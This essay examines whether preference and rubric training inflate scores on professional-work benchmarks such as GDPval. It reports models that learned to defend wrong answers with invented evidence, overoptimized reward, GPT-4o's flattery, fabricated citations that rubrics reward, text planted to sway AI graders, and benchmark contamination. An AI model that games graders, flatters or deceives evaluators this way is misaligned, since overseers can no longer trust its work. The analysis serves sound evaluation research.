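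Training has a similar effect but changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The first model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If pleasing the grader conflicts with doing the work well, the grade can rise while quality falls. For example, a model might learn to cut caveats from a legal memo because graders prefer a clear recommendation.

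Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one reward model as a stand-in for true human judgement and trained others to imitate it, then optimized against the imitations. The imitations' scores kept rising, while the stand-in's score rose at first and then fell. For selection among many outputs, they fitted the curve:

true reward = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

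Here *d* measures how far optimization has moved the outputs from the original model's, and *α* and *β* are constants. True reward peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*), and optimizing beyond that point makes the work worse. A professional evaluation has no stand-in for true quality, so a developer who watches only the grade can't tell where the peak is.

### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested how RLHF affects people's ability to judge a model's output. They applied RLHF to models that answered questions about long passages and to models that wrote programs. Human evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions with known answers.

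Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. On the reading questions, models learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, they wrote partly wrong code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests the evaluators tried. The researchers had used a standard training method and had not asked the models to deceive.

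The models in that experiment were small and are now old, and GDPval's graders have much more time and the reference files. But the deliverables they grade are also much longer than an answer to a reading question, and the graders don't redo the calculations. The experiment shows that a gain in approval can come entirely from persuasion, but it doesn't show that GDPval's gains did.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Trials with users before the release had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

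*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the problem lies among the best outputs, where a reward often doesn't distinguish an excellent answer from a very good one. If so, the problem grows as models improve. A grader who could easily reject GPT-4o's broken files now has to choose between two polished reports, and a model in training will be rewarded for whatever small feature determines the grader's choice.

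### Rubrics as rewards

A developer can reward a program for passing its tests, but no such test exists for a care plan. One answer is to use rubrics in training as well as in evaluation. Gunjal and colleagues did this for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). An AI grader checks each criterion, and in the simplest version the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

reward = Σ*wⱼcⱼ* / Σ*wⱼ*

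Each *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The developer no longer has to rely on a grader's overall impression. A polished memo that ignores a limitation period loses points if one of the criteria covers that omission.

The rubric-grading instructions for AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' test of long office projects, show how a rubric can still reward the wrong thing. They tell the AI grader not to fail a deliverable merely because it can't check a cited source, and to judge whether citations are "present, specific, and well-formed". This is reasonable for a grader that receives only the deliverable, but an invented citation in the right format would also earn the point. If a developer used the same instructions in training, a model could learn that inventing a source earns the same reward as finding one.

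Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, offers a partial remedy by checking for false statements as well as grading against a rubric. Each task's rubric has 44 to 90 criteria. A separate AI model compares the deliverable with the case documents and lists false statements, and another model tries to dismiss each finding. If even one material falsehood survives this check, the task scores zero regardless of its rubric result. Harvey's studies had found that experts choosing between two thorough answers often based their choice on whether an answer contained invented content.

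The check covers the deliverable's claims about the case documents but not its citations to case law and statutes, so a made-up precedent would not trigger the penalty. The judges are also told to ignore any text in the work that addresses them or asks for a different verdict. A human lawyer would disregard such text, but an AI grader might obey it, and training would then reward the model for writing it.

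### Public tasks

OpenAI published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks in the gold subset and opened its automated grader to the public. Outsiders can now repeat the test, but developers also have nearly everything they need to train for it. A developer could have a model attempt the tasks repeatedly, score the attempts with an AI grader and reinforce the best ones. Even if no developer trained for the test deliberately, the requests could end up in training data collected from the web.

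No published evidence shows that a developer has trained on the gold subset. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private test material in its Intelligence Index to 40% to make it harder for AI companies to game the results. It did not cite any case involving GDPval. GDPval-AA had the largest weight in the Index in June, at 20%, but Artificial Analysis removed it in version 5.0 without giving a reason in its methodology.

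Agents could also find existing answers during the test, because GDPval-AA gives them web search. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in the Index, scans each agent's actions and gives an attempt zero if the agent looked up the solution. Artificial Analysis describes no such scan for GDPval-AA. Research is a legitimate part of most office work, so a scan would have to distinguish an agent researching a booking system for a concierge task from one that found somebody else's answer to the same task.

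OpenAI can test for exposure because it has kept about 1,100 GDPval tasks private. It could have experts grade a new model on the gold subset and a sample of private tasks, and do the same for GPT-5, which it released before the gold subset became public. If GPT-5 scored the same on both sets but the new model scored 10 points higher on the gold subset, exposure would be the most likely explanation. The comparison needs GPT-5 because the private tasks are slightly shorter and might be easier.

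### Evidence that the work improves too

Training on preferences has also produced gains that outside checks confirm. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT, an early model they trained with RLHF. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. People had evidently preferred accurate answers often enough for the model to become more accurate. The training also made the model worse on several standard language tests, until the team added a correction.

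Rubric training has similar support. Gunjal and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over training with an AI grader's overall scores. That result is weak evidence on its own, because HealthBench also uses rubrics. The same method improved results by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions with known answers, where a pleasing style doesn't raise the score. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is consistent with grades rising faster than the quality they are meant to measure, but the two tests cover subjects too different to prove it.

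*Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that, on tests with known answers, model rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy. This is evidence against the view that such comparisons mainly reward style. However, the result only concerns questions with right answers, and training a model hard against a particular judge could end that agreement.

For professional deliverables, the evidence is mixed and indirect. GPT-5.2 Pro's large gain over GPT-5 on GDPval didn't carry over to PRBench's finance questions, which is what one might expect if OpenAI had optimized for the look of finished files. But the acceptance rates of OpenAI's models on *Remote Labor Index* have risen along with their GDPval scores. OpenAI hasn't published what it trained these models on, so nobody outside the company can attribute either result to expert preferences. A developer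 could test the effect of this training by training two copies of a model, only one of them on experts' preferences, and having accountants count the wrong figures in each copy's spreadsheets.
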